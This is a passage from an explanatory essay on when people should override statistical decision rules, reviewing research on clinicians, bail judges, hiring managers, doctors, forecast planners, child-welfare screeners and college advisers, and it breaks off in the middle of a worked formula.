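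Delays also increase when several people can each hold a case. If five reviewers each independently hold a random 5 per cent of cases, 23 per cent of cases end up on hold. With ten reviewers, it is 40 per cent. Real reviewers would tend to hold the same cases, which would lower these figures, but fear of blame would raise them. A reviewer will probably have to explain letting through a case that goes badly, but may never hear about a harmless case she held. She therefore has good reason to set her threshold below $1/(1+K)$. If enough reviewers do this, the rule becomes "always hold" in practice, even though nobody decided that it should.

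Mistaken holds are hard to detect, because a hold removes the evidence that would show whether it was needed. Dawes and colleagues discuss a study of violence on a psychiatric ward, where the staff's predictions may have looked poor because the staff took precautions with patients they expected to become violent. A sound prediction could then look like a false alarm. Dawes and colleagues objected to this defence of clinicians, complaining that it takes a new excuse to explain away the findings in each field and that no data support the excuses.

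That is a fair complaint about a large body of research, most of which does not have this problem. A one-way override always has it, however, because the judge can say that every held case would have gone wrong and nobody can prove otherwise. Meehl's remedy of counting how often confident people turn out to be right requires outcomes, and held cases have none. An organisation could get some by releasing a few held cases at random, but the larger $K$ is, the less anyone will want to do so.

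The shorter a hold is, the smaller the chance of trouble needed to justify it. Suppose a wrongful release is as bad as 30 weeks of needless delay. For a one-week hold, $K$ is 30, and a 3 per cent chance of trouble is enough. A ten-week hold needs a 25 per cent chance, and a year's hold 63 per cent. Without a time limit, a suspicion that justified only a week of checking can keep a case on hold for a year. Even a short hold is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to find out whether the trouble is real and can put it right, much as the sociologist should telephone Professor X before believing the rumour about his leg.

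## Evidence that people see too many exceptions

The judge with the 5 per cent false-alarm rate is hypothetical, and a more careful judge would have done better than the rule. But in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 review in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl wrote that real clinicians who are free to change a formula's conclusions apparently find too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones.

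### Clinicians who had the formula's answer

Testing that claim requires a study in which clinicians see the formula's answer and may depart from it, not one in which the clinician and the formula work separately. The 1989 review relied mainly on two such studies.

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg used a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. His rule added a patient's scores on three of its scales, subtracted the scores on two others, and classed the patient as psychotic if the result was 45 or more. It was right for 70 per cent of 861 patients. Twenty-nine judges, both trainees and practising psychologists, read the same profiles and averaged 62 per cent. Goldberg later gave judges the rule's answer for each profile and let them use it as they liked. They generally improved a little, but none reached 70 per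 cent, so every judge would have done better by always following the rule.

In 1984, Leli and Filskov had clinicians look for progressive brain dysfunction in the results of intelligence tests. A rule built on earlier patients classified 83 per cent of new cases correctly. Inexperienced clinicians who saw the rule's answer classified 68 per cent correctly. Experienced clinicians improved from 58 per cent without the rule's answer to 75 per cent with it, but they would have reached 83 per cent by always following it. If the diagnosis was a plain yes or no, then in every hundred cases the experienced clinicians changed eight more of the rule's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and the inexperienced clinicians changed fifteen more.

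Two studies are not much to rest a general claim on, and these two have the same gap. The clinicians worked from test scores and had almost no information that the rule lacked (Goldberg's judges could see some further scales of the same questionnaire), so nobody in either study could have noticed a broken leg. The studies show that people with the same facts as a formula, and its answer too, still depart from it more than they should, but not how people do when they have information that the formula lacks. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought that clinicians who overrode the formula less often might gain an advantage over it, and said that nobody had studied this properly.

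Economists have since examined overrides in much larger numbers, and in real decisions where people did have facts that the rule left out.

### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that a released defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. A pretrial agency gave them a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6. The report recommended detaining defendants with the top score for new crimes, about 16 per cent of the total. It also included information that the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges and whether the defendant was homeless. Judges generally decided from this report, before a video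 hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

Judges are hard to compare with an algorithm. Suppose a judge releases 85 of 100 defendants, and 13 of the 85 get into trouble. We would want to compare them with the 85 defendants who had the lowest risk scores, but the judge will have detained some of those, so we don't know whether they would have got into trouble. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 per cent, if all the detained defendants would have got into trouble, to 98 per cent, if none would have.

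The court's rota offers a way round this problem. The court runs day and night, and defendants get whichever judge is on shift. For people arrested at the same time and place, the assignment is close to random, so the judges face defendants who are about equally risky on average. But the judges differ a lot in strictness, with release rates from just above 70 per cent to over 95 per cent.

Angelova and colleagues therefore plotted each judge's release rate against the share of that judge's released defendants who got into trouble. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent, which gave an estimate that 14.7 per cent of defendants would have got into trouble if the judges had detained nobody. They then did the same for defendants below a given risk score. For the roughly 85 per cent of defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the estimate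 was 13.8 per cent. Repeating this at different cut-offs shows how the algorithm would have performed at every release rate the judges used.

They could then compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, which separates strictness from skill. A judge who detains more people than the algorithm recommends, but follows its ranking, will match its results exactly.

The weak point is that the researchers have to assume the line keeps the same slope where they extend it. They don't have to extend it far, because many judges released nearly all the low-risk defendants. When they stopped the line at the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, the main result hardly changed.

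In a study by Angelova and colleagues, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, judges detained 12 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining. Compared with the algorithm's decisions at the same release rates, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had released defendants at random, although the margin of error on that figure runs from about 40 per cent to nearly all of them.

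It seems incredible that judges could do worse than a coin, but their totals point the same way. They released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those got into trouble. Had they released everybody, the estimate is 14.7 per cent. Both figures can be right only if the people they detained were less risky than the people they let go, with a misconduct rate of roughly 9 per cent. (This is a rough figure. The 14.7 has a standard error of one point, so the 9 could easily be ten points out. It is also a rate and not a count. Releasing everybody would have meant more trouble in total, about 14.7 incidents per hundred defendants instead of 13.2.)

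Some of these overrides may have come from errors in setting bail rather than judgements about danger. The researchers counted defendants as detained if they could not pay the bail the judge set, so a judge who did not know what a defendant could afford might detain someone she meant to release, or release someone she meant to hold. The less successful judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail, and did particularly badly when they set it. So part of the 2.4 points probably comes from misjudging what people could pay.

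### The judges who beat the algorithm

The remaining 10 per cent or so of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, though the margin of error runs from none to a little over a fifth. The differences between judges were not just luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point worse than the algorithm's in the earlier half was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the later half.

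To see what the good judges were like, the researchers divided all 62 into a high-skill and a low-skill group. They put a judge in the high-skill group if the estimated chance that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent. That is a generous test, but the group still had misconduct rates 1.5 points below the algorithm's. Some of this gap is probably luck too, since the researchers used the same cases to pick the group and to score it.

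High-skill judges did not clearly differ from the others in years of experience, sex, race, political party, or whether they had a law degree or had been prosecutors. Only a background in law enforcement mattered, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. More surprisingly, high-skill judges and the others overrode the algorithm equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

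The difference seems to lie in how the judges used private information, meaning facts they could see but the algorithm did not use. Angelova and colleagues tested this by building a statistical model of each group of judges, which used the algorithm's inputs to predict whom they would release. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The low-skill judges did worse than their model, but the high-skill judges did better than theirs, so whatever made the high-skill judges depart from their usual pattern was helping.

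This goes some way to answer a question that Grove and Meehl had to leave open in 1996, when no study had separated exceptions from weighting errors. The low-skill judges' misconduct rates were 3.5 points above the algorithm's. Their habitual use of the recorded facts accounts for only 0.7 of that, so most of the harm came from departures that even a model of their own habits could not predict. (It doesn't settle the matter. A judge who weighs the same recorded facts differently from one day to the next would show up in the same place as one who chases misleading private facts.)

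Angelova and colleagues considered their estimates too imprecise to say reliably how any one judge performed, even though the average judge in this study heard about 610 cases and overrode in about 110 of them. An organisation that kept score, as Meehl advised, so that it could let only its best judges override might therefore struggle to identify them.

### Managers who hired against the test

Bail judges have little time and an unusual job, but *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied more ordinary decisions, those of hiring managers at fifteen firms. The firms were all hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre work, and had trouble keeping people. The median worker stayed 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. The firms adopted an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. They encouraged managers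 to use the rating but let them choose whom to hire.

Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed just over 25 per cent longer than workers hired without it. The researchers then asked whether managers who overrode the test did better or worse than those who followed it.

For this they needed a fair count of exceptions, because a manager with no green applicants can't pass one over. They took all the applicants that one manager was considering for one location in one month, and counted an exception for every pair in which the lower-rated applicant got a job and the higher-rated one did not. Then they divided by the largest number of such pairs the manager could have produced. With $h$ for people hired and $u$ for people not hired, and $g$, $y$ and $r$ for the colours,

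$$\text{exception rate} = \frac{h_y u_g + h_r (u_g + u_y)}{\text{largest possible number}}.$$

Suppose a manager has ten green, six yellow and four red applicants for five jobs, and hires three greens, one yellow and one red. The yellow was hired ahead of seven greens, and the red ahead of seven greens and five yellows, which makes 19 pairs in which a lower-rated applicant was chosen over a higher-rated one. The worst possible choice, all four reds and a yellow, would have made 70 such pairs. The exception rate is therefore 19/70, or 27 per cent, fairly close to the average of 22 per cent across some 3,700 pools of applicants.

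Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants to choose from, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires staying about 6 per cent less time. The gap between managers near the top and bottom of the range was about 15 per cent. The pattern also held across locations. The test increased how long hires stayed by just over 25 per cent at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 per cent where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

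This is a correlation across managers, and Hoffman and colleagues discuss several ways it could mislead. The data show who started work but not who received an offer. If all the green applicants turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow would seem to have made an exception. But the result held in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely. A manager might also have had a weak set of greens that month and been right to pass them over.

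To check that, the researchers found people whom a manager had passed over one month and hired later. If the exceptions were sound, the lower-rated people who went in ahead of them should have stayed longer. They did not. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellow, which is too small a difference to be sure of. Greens and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 14 and 12 per cent longer. (People whom a manager eventually hires may be better than those whom nobody ever hires, so this check probably flatters the passed-over group somewhat.)

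The test and the managers were predicting how workers would do in a simple job, where each worker did one main task alone. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a manager's impressions may be more useful where the work is complex or skilled.

### Departures from a medical guideline

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Anticoagulants, drugs that make the blood less likely to clot, lower that risk but can cause serious bleeding. Doctors often don't follow the written guidelines on which patients should have these drugs.

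In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020) examined whether doctors departed from the guideline because they did not know it. They searched doctors' notes for each doctor's first mention of the guideline. After that point doctors followed it more closely, but still far from perfectly, so many of the remaining departures were overrides by people who knew the rule. The researchers then used eight randomised trials to estimate how much the drugs help different kinds of patients. Withholding the drugs would make sense for patients who would gain little from them, but most departures could not be justified this way. Stricter adherence could prevent 24 per cent more strokes (22 per cent in the paper's 2022 version), a much larger gain than the researchers expected from telling more doctors about the guideline.

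The test depends on what the trials measured, and the same researchers have become more cautious about that. In slides from 2025, Abaluck and colleagues note that trials usually exclude higher-risk patients and that guidelines often give no advice on patients with several illnesses. One in five people on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, has five or more chronic conditions. A doctor who departs from the guideline for such a patient may well be wrong, but no trial has shown that. Some evidence also supports the doctors. In *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (2021), Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do.

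### Where spurious exceptions come from

A dramatic recent event can make an ordinary case look like an exception. Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges' decisions just after the judges heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another violent felony while on release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the crime provided almost no information about the next defendant. Yet the judges' release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the following four shifts, then returned to normal. Only the low-skill judges showed the drop. It came mostly from low-risk defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and it was 10 points for non-white defendants but less than 1 point for white ones. Misconduct among released defendants barely changed, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

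Doctors do something similar. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Manasvini Singh, which found that after a caesarean went wrong, obstetricians were more likely to choose a vaginal birth for their next patient, and vice versa. The patients did worse as a result.

Weak cues also get too much weight when they are easy to see. Low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release defendants who had no telephone number or an address in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. Low-skill judges were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, though that charge did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, low-skill judges gave more importance to race, while high-skill judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

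Both groups made the subtler mistake of counting probation and parole twice. Among defendants with the same risk score, they were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone who was already on probation or parole, even though the score included that fact. A judge who sees "on parole" in the report may think she has found a reason to be stricter than the algorithm recommends. This mistake is probably easy to make with any rule when the person using it can't see how it works.

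Bail judges get very little useful feedback that could correct these habits. The people they detain can't get into trouble, and most of those they release against the algorithm's recommendation don't. On the study's figures, about 29 per cent of these releases ended in misconduct. Overrides also include detentions, so misconduct followed only about 13 per cent of all overrides, which is about the same rate as when judges did as the algorithm recommended. A judge who recorded every outcome she could see would therefore find no sign that her overrides were doing harm.

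The hiring managers were not much better placed to learn from their mistakes, because they generally did not supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that managers who did would have more chance to correct mistaken beliefs, but they didn't test this. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about the defendants who got into trouble after release, but they didn't test their suggestion either. It might help, but it would still leave out everyone who was in jail, and regular bad news about released defendants could produce more of the panic that follows a violent arrest.

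Memory probably adds to the problem. The invented judge would have nearly nineteen true stories from her thousand cases of being right when the rule was wrong. Her failures were twice as common, but they make poor stories. The 1989 review also pointed to hindsight. Once people know how a case ended, they tend to think they would have predicted it.

All this encourages people to believe they are good at spotting exceptions, and that belief seems to have little to do with whether they are. The low-skill bail judges overrode just as often as the best ones, though they would have overridden less if they had known how good they were. The hiring managers who departed most from the test had the worst results. Hoffman and colleagues cite psychologists who found that interviewers are often overconfident about their ability to read candidates, and a manager who trusts her reading of people will think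 more candidates deserve an exception.

### Perhaps they wanted something else

People can override a rule for reasons unrelated to prediction, such as mercy, and a study that counts only rearrests would treat those overrides as forecasting errors. If enough overrides are like that, these studies show that people disagree with the rule's aims, not that they see exceptions that aren't there.

The objection doesn't apply to the two early studies, in which the clinicians' only task was to give the right diagnosis. The bail judges had legal instructions to consider only misconduct. But they might still care more about violence than about missed court dates, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the comparison separately for missed court dates, new arrests and new arrests for violence, with similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 per cent of judges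 did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90 per cent before the weighting.

About a third of the judges produced smaller gaps than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants with the same underlying risk. But few can have been giving up accuracy for the sake of racial fairness, because the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer.

A judge might deliberately be lenient with young defendants. That would make her look unskilled overall, but she should match the algorithm among young defendants alone, because the comparison accounts for how many people she releases. The researchers compared judges with the algorithm within groups defined by age, race, education and severity of the charge. In every group, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. The researchers could not test for leniency based on unrecorded reasons, such as a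 sick parent at home.

Fear of blame is a more likely motive. Albright (2025) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, apparently because judges who followed it would face less blame if things went wrong. Judges who fear blame may detain people they correctly see as low-risk in order to protect themselves, but nobody else has a reason to let them override on those grounds.

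Hoffman and colleagues checked whether exceptions brought in more productive workers, since a hiring manager could reasonably prefer someone who will leave in two months but work twice as fast. In data on output per hour for 62,427 workers at six of the firms, managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people. The estimated effect was slightly negative, and precise enough to rule out all but a trivial gain. Output per hour doesn't cover everything a manager might value, such as how pleasant someone is to work with. The data also can't separate managers who misjudged applicants from managers who favoured people like themselves, but the firm loses in either case.

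The doctors have the best case for departing from the rule. A doctor who withholds an anticoagulant is weighing a possible stroke against a possible bleed, and may reasonably fear the bleed more than the people who wrote the guideline did, particularly if the patient is too frail to have been enrolled in a trial. Abaluck and colleagues answer that the departures mostly don't follow the differences in benefit that the trials could measure. This counts against doctors who thought the drug wouldn't work for a particular patient, but less against those who thought it would work and feared the harm.

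## When people know something the rule does not

Private information is what a person knows that the rule does not use, such as a patient's frailty when a doctor is applying a guideline that doesn't include it. Anyone who meets people face to face has a lot of private information about them, but most of it is useless for any given forecast, like the colour of a defendant's shirt at a bail hearing. Private information is a reason to override the rule only if it bears on the outcome and the person uses it well, as the one in ten bail judges who beat the algorithm seem to have done.

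Researchers rarely have a record of what a person privately knew, but they can look for its effects. When two cases have identical recorded facts, a forecaster who knows only those facts can't do better than chance at telling the cases apart. If she regularly does better, she must know something else, even if she can't put it into words.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, give this idea an exact form. Let $X$ be the facts the rule uses, $Y$ the outcome and $J$ the person's judgement. If the person is making no use of relevant private information, then

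$$P(Y \mid X, J) = P(Y \mid X).$$

If hearing a person's judgement changes the odds even when we already know the recorded facts, then no formula that uses only those facts, however sophisticated, can capture everything the person knows.

### Swapping the answers

Suppose two patients arrive at an emergency room with identical entries on their records. The doctor admits Ann and sends Bob home. Ann turns out to need urgent treatment and Bob doesn't, so the doctor has made no mistakes. If she had sent Ann home and admitted Bob, she would have made two. With only the records to go on, she was equally likely to make either choice, so one pair is weak evidence that she knew something the records didn't show. If she saw six such pairs, she would admit the right patient every time by luck only once in 64.

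The test by Alur and colleagues does this on a large scale:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded facts are the same, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's mistakes.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it comes up heads, swap the expert's two answers. Then count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, say 1,000.
5. Work out how often the shuffled answers had fewer mistakes than the real ones, settling ties at random. If this hardly ever happened, the expert was using private information.

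They tried it on 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the gut. The rule was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which turns nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure, into a number from 0 to 23. Patients counted as needing admission if they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

Most pairs are uninformative because the doctors treated both patients alike or both had the same outcome. Among 1,000 pairs with identical entries, swapping the doctors' decisions would have changed the number of mistakes in only 44. The doctors had chosen correctly in 42 of those and wrongly in 2, which would almost never happen by chance. Among just the 100 closest pairs, six were informative, and the doctors were right in five. That could easily be luck, so the test is of little use to anyone who makes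 only a few decisions a year.

Nobody knows exactly what the doctors had noticed. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners as one possibility. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, but the score ignores them, and the patient's electronic record may not list them. The doctor can simply ask. (Admission might also have affected the outcome, since a patient who is already in a hospital bed is easier to operate on. This is less of a worry than it sounds, because a specialist usually made that later decision, not the emergency doctor.)

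The same doctors made the right admission decision only 55 per cent of the time, because they admitted 86 per cent of patients and only about 42 per cent turned out to need it. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60 per cent of the time, and would have caught 98 per cent of the patients who needed a bed, compared with the doctors' 99 per cent. A person can therefore have real private information and still be less accurate than the rule. But some of this gap comes from the doctors' caution. Admitting everyone with a score above 0 would also have caught 99 per cent, but would have been right 53 per cent of the time, so the doctors did at least as well as the score at the same level of caution.

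### How much the extra knowledge is worth

Even if doctors notice something the score misses, a hospital still needs to know when to listen to them. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied this question using the same patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. They sorted the patients into seven groups so that, within each group, simple decision trees using the score and its nine inputs could do little to separate high-risk from low-risk patients. The doctors' decisions still carried some information about who would get worse. But adding those decisions to the forecasts for 724 new patients lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference within the margin of error.

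The hospital could do better by using the doctors' judgement selectively. Alur and colleagues tried an arrangement in which doctors decided only for the group where their judgement added most, and a fixed rule settled the other 86 per cent of cases. Needless admissions fell from 77 per cent of the patients who didn't need a bed to 54 per cent. But the arrangement caught only 97.4 per cent of those who did need one, below the 99 per cent minimum in clinical guidelines. It may not be safe enough to use, but it suggests that a hospital could get much of the benefit of the doctors' knowledge from a small share of cases.

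An expert can also improve on an algorithm without any private facts. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), three radiologists and eight algorithms looked for partly collapsed lungs in 500 chest X-rays. On average they were about equally good. But in 148 of the cases all eight algorithms said the lung had collapsed, and there the radiologists correctly cleared between 19 and 48 per cent of the healthy patients. They had seen nothing but the X-ray, so they must have read the same evidence differently. (They also missed between 7 and 27 per cent of the real collapses in that group. And the "correct" answers came from a vote among five other radiologists, who may share their habits.)

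An organisation's next step should depend on why an expert outperforms its algorithm. If she makes better use of the recorded facts, a better algorithm might match her accuracy. But if a doctor does better because she has asked a patient about blood thinners, someone has to record the answer before any algorithm can use it.

### Sales planners and their adjustments

Many companies have software that forecasts sales of each product and planners who adjust the forecasts. The planners often have relevant information that the software may lack, such as that the company is about to advertise a product, or that a factory has closed and there will be little to sell.

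Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and the sales that followed. In three of the companies, judgmental adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, which also more often moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

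*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) is an earlier account of the same project by two of the researchers. The four companies, all based in Britain, were a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. The food company's planners changed 91 per cent of the forecasts from their expensive software. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took up about 80 hours of its managers' time. Yet the adjustments reduced the average percentage error at the three companies other than the retailer by only 3.6 points. If those companies had made only the downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

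Algebra helps explain why the size of a change matters. Suppose the software forecasts $F$, the planner changes this to $F + a$, and actual sales are $F + e$. The change improves the forecast if $|e-a|$ is smaller than $|e|$, which happens only if $a$ has the same sign as $e$ and is less than twice its size. So a planner who adds 100 units improves the forecast only if sales exceed the software's forecast by more than 50.

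Now suppose sales normally vary around the software's forecast with a standard deviation of 50 units. The table shows how often an adjustment helps if the planner's reason is sound, so that sales really do shift by the amount she expects, and how often it helps if there is nothing behind it. (The figures are invented, and assume that the variation follows a normal curve.)

| Adjustment | Helps if the reason is sound | Helps if it is not |
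|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 52% | 48% |
| 100 units | 84% | 16% |

A small adjustment is about as likely to hurt as to help, even when the planner is right. A large one usually helps if there is a good reason for it and usually does damage otherwise. Large adjustments tended to help, which is some evidence that planners often had good reasons for making them.

Fildes and Goodwin suggest why. A planner who makes a big change and gets it wrong may have to answer to senior managers, so she needs strong evidence first. Small changes don't carry that risk. Some planners seemed to tweak forecasts just to show they were doing their job, and a consultant told the researchers that people changed more items early in review meetings than later, when they were tired. Broken-leg information matters as much for the later items as for the early ones, so this looks like tinkering.

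They attribute the difference between upward and downward changes to optimism. Planners hear from enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing, and expect too much from a promotion or a price cut. Few people in a company have a reason to exaggerate bad news. A shortage also affects sales more predictably than a promotion does, because customers may ignore an advertisement but can't buy a product that is out of stock.

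Part of the difference may come from the way Fildes and Goodwin measured error. If a company sells 100 units, a forecast of 300 is out by 200 per cent, but even a forecast of zero is out by only 100 per cent. Percentage errors can therefore be much larger for forecasts that are too high than for those that are too low. But this can't explain why more than a third of the upward changes in the three companies went the wrong way, because the direction of a change doesn't depend on how error is measured.

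Upward adjustments raised the retailer's average error from 32 to 65 per cent. However, its planners were often estimating how much stock to hold so that the shops would seldom run out, and calling this a forecast. It would be unfair to count those adjustments as bad predictions, although other managers might well have mistaken them for predictions.

A later and larger study, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), is less encouraging about private information. It reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the software lacked. They also seemed to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues. Their adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Large downward adjustments again did well and upward ones badly.

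If planners rarely used such information well, some of the good downward changes may have corrected software that forecast too high. That would be a fault in the rule, which the company could fix for every product at once. The size and direction of a change are therefore only rough signs of a real exception. They would become less reliable if a company used them to decide which changes to allow, because a planner who wanted to tinker could make the change bigger.

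A better check is to write down the reason for each change and see later whether reasons of that kind held up. Meehl gave clinicians similar advice about their confidence. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69 per cent said their companies recorded reasons, but Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

### When the score itself is wrong

Workers on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from public records about the family. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. The county later discovered that some database queries had been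 returning zeros by mistake, so workers had seen wrong scores for some families, though most of these scores were only slightly off.

This gave De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a rare chance to see how people treat a rule that has gone wrong. They recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. The workers did not treat all families with the same displayed score alike, as they would have if they had followed the score blindly. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, and only about 30 per cent of the rest.

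The workers were less good at spotting scores that were too high. This was clearest in the top range, where they investigated 66 per cent of all the families flagged for a mandatory investigation and still investigated 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. Perhaps they thought a needless visit was much less serious than missing a child in danger, so a modest doubt about a high score wasn't enough to make them skip the investigation.

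A decision that matches the corrected score isn't necessarily right, since the model also makes mistakes when its inputs are correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also looked at what happened after the investigation, when a social worker decides whether to open a case. Among investigated families in the same 11-to-15 range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, and for 15 per cent of the others. So the hotline workers were finding families who needed help, at least in the judgement of a colleague who had visited them.

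The workers had information that the tool lacked. They had heard the call, and they could look up the correct entries in the family's records. The tool was supposed to use those entries too, and only a fault had kept them out. A worker who saw a long history of earlier reports next to a low score could tell that the score didn't match the records, without any special insight into the family. The workers made these corrections case by case, apparently without realising that the tool had a fault.

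The study examined past decisions, so it can't show which of these sources made the difference. It does show that access to the raw facts can be valuable. If the county had saved time by showing workers only the score, it would have removed one of the main ways of noticing that something was wrong.

### College advisers

At Georgia State University, software warns advisers when a student may be in trouble, and the advisers decide what to do. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied advisers there who had taken part in a randomised trial. One student had a medical condition and couldn't walk far, so the adviser made a timetable with classrooms close together. Like Professor X's broken leg, the condition limited the student's movement and wasn't in the data.

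Here the advisers were trying to change the outcome as well as predict it, which makes private information harder to test for. Schechtman and colleagues say that an adviser uses such information expertly only if three conditions hold: the action helps the student, the adviser chose it because of a circumstance the algorithm couldn't see, and it helps this student more than it would have helped one without that circumstance. They prove that records of actions and outcomes alone can never establish all three, because the same data can arise whether or not the adviser has this expertise.

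They could still use an adapted version of the swapping test to check for a necessary condition. They paired students with similar backgrounds and tested whether the adviser's actions predicted which of the two would do better or worse. Of 20 types of action, five passed. Those five made up 67 per cent of everything the advisers did, and the study calls them potentially "expertly targeted".

The word "potentially" matters because three of the five types predicted worse results. For example, students who were told to make an appointment tended to get lower grades. The advisers' notes suggest that they gave this advice to students who were already in difficulty, most often because the students had missed or failed to book earlier meetings, though the advice could also have done harm. Students who were recommended a timetable were more likely to stay at university, but a student who asks about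 next term's classes was probably planning to come back anyway.

The researchers also didn't have the software's actual risk scores, so they matched students on what the university knew when they enrolled, such as school grades and entrance tests. An adviser who reacted to poor first-term marks would pass the test, even though the university already had those marks on its computers. The notes are better evidence than the two-thirds figure. They describe homelessness, a refund cheque sent to the wrong bank, and credits from elsewhere that the university hadn't yet recorded.

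After four years, students in the trial who had these advisers had an average grade 0.16 points higher than other students. But the package also included the software and regular reviews of degree plans, and each adviser had far fewer students than usual. Of the eleven institutions in the wider trial, Georgia State was the only one where the package clearly worked. The result fits the idea that skilled discretion matters, but the trial didn't test discretion separately from the rest of the package.

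### A trial in a bail court

One way to separate a person's contribution from an algorithm's is to decide at random whether the person sees the algorithm's answer. Imai and colleagues did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, in what Schechtman and colleagues describe as the first randomised field experiment on a pretrial risk score. The judge received the score and its recommendation in randomly chosen cases and decided the others without them. Providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

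In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) used the same trial and found that the algorithm's recommendations didn't make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate. Angelova and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their mid-Atlantic city, where most judges did worse than the algorithm.

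The two results may not conflict as much as they seem to. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so a badly placed cut-off couldn't affect the comparison. The Wisconsin study used the algorithm's actual recommendations, which depended on its cut-off. If that cut-off was too strict, the algorithm could rank defendants better than the judge and still make more mistakes. Or the Wisconsin judge may have known more than the hurried judges in the other city. A court considering limits on overrides would want to know which explanation is right, because it is easier to move a cut-off than to replace a judge's knowledge.

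### Splitting the difference

People with good private information may still waste it when they combine it with the rule's answer. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong suspected that people average their own view with the algorithm's, using about the same weights every time, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. According to Schechtman and colleagues' summary of the finding, people then rely too much on the algorithm when their own insight is valuable, and too little when it isn't.

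Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 for a product, and a planner knows about a promotion that will raise them to 140. If she splits the difference, which looks like a sensible compromise, she forecasts 120 and uses only half of what she knows. For the next product, also forecast at 100, she has no special information, only a feeling that 85 would be closer. Splitting the difference looks just as sensible here, but her forecast of 92.5 makes a good forecast worse.

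We can work out what this habit costs. Say that private information matters for one product in ten, where it shifts sales by 40 units, and that the planner's own forecasts are typically out by 15. The algorithm is right about everything except the shift. If she gives her own view a constant weight $w$, her average squared error is

$$0.1 \times 40^2 (1-w)^2 + 15^2 w^2 = 160(1-w)^2 + 225w^2.$$

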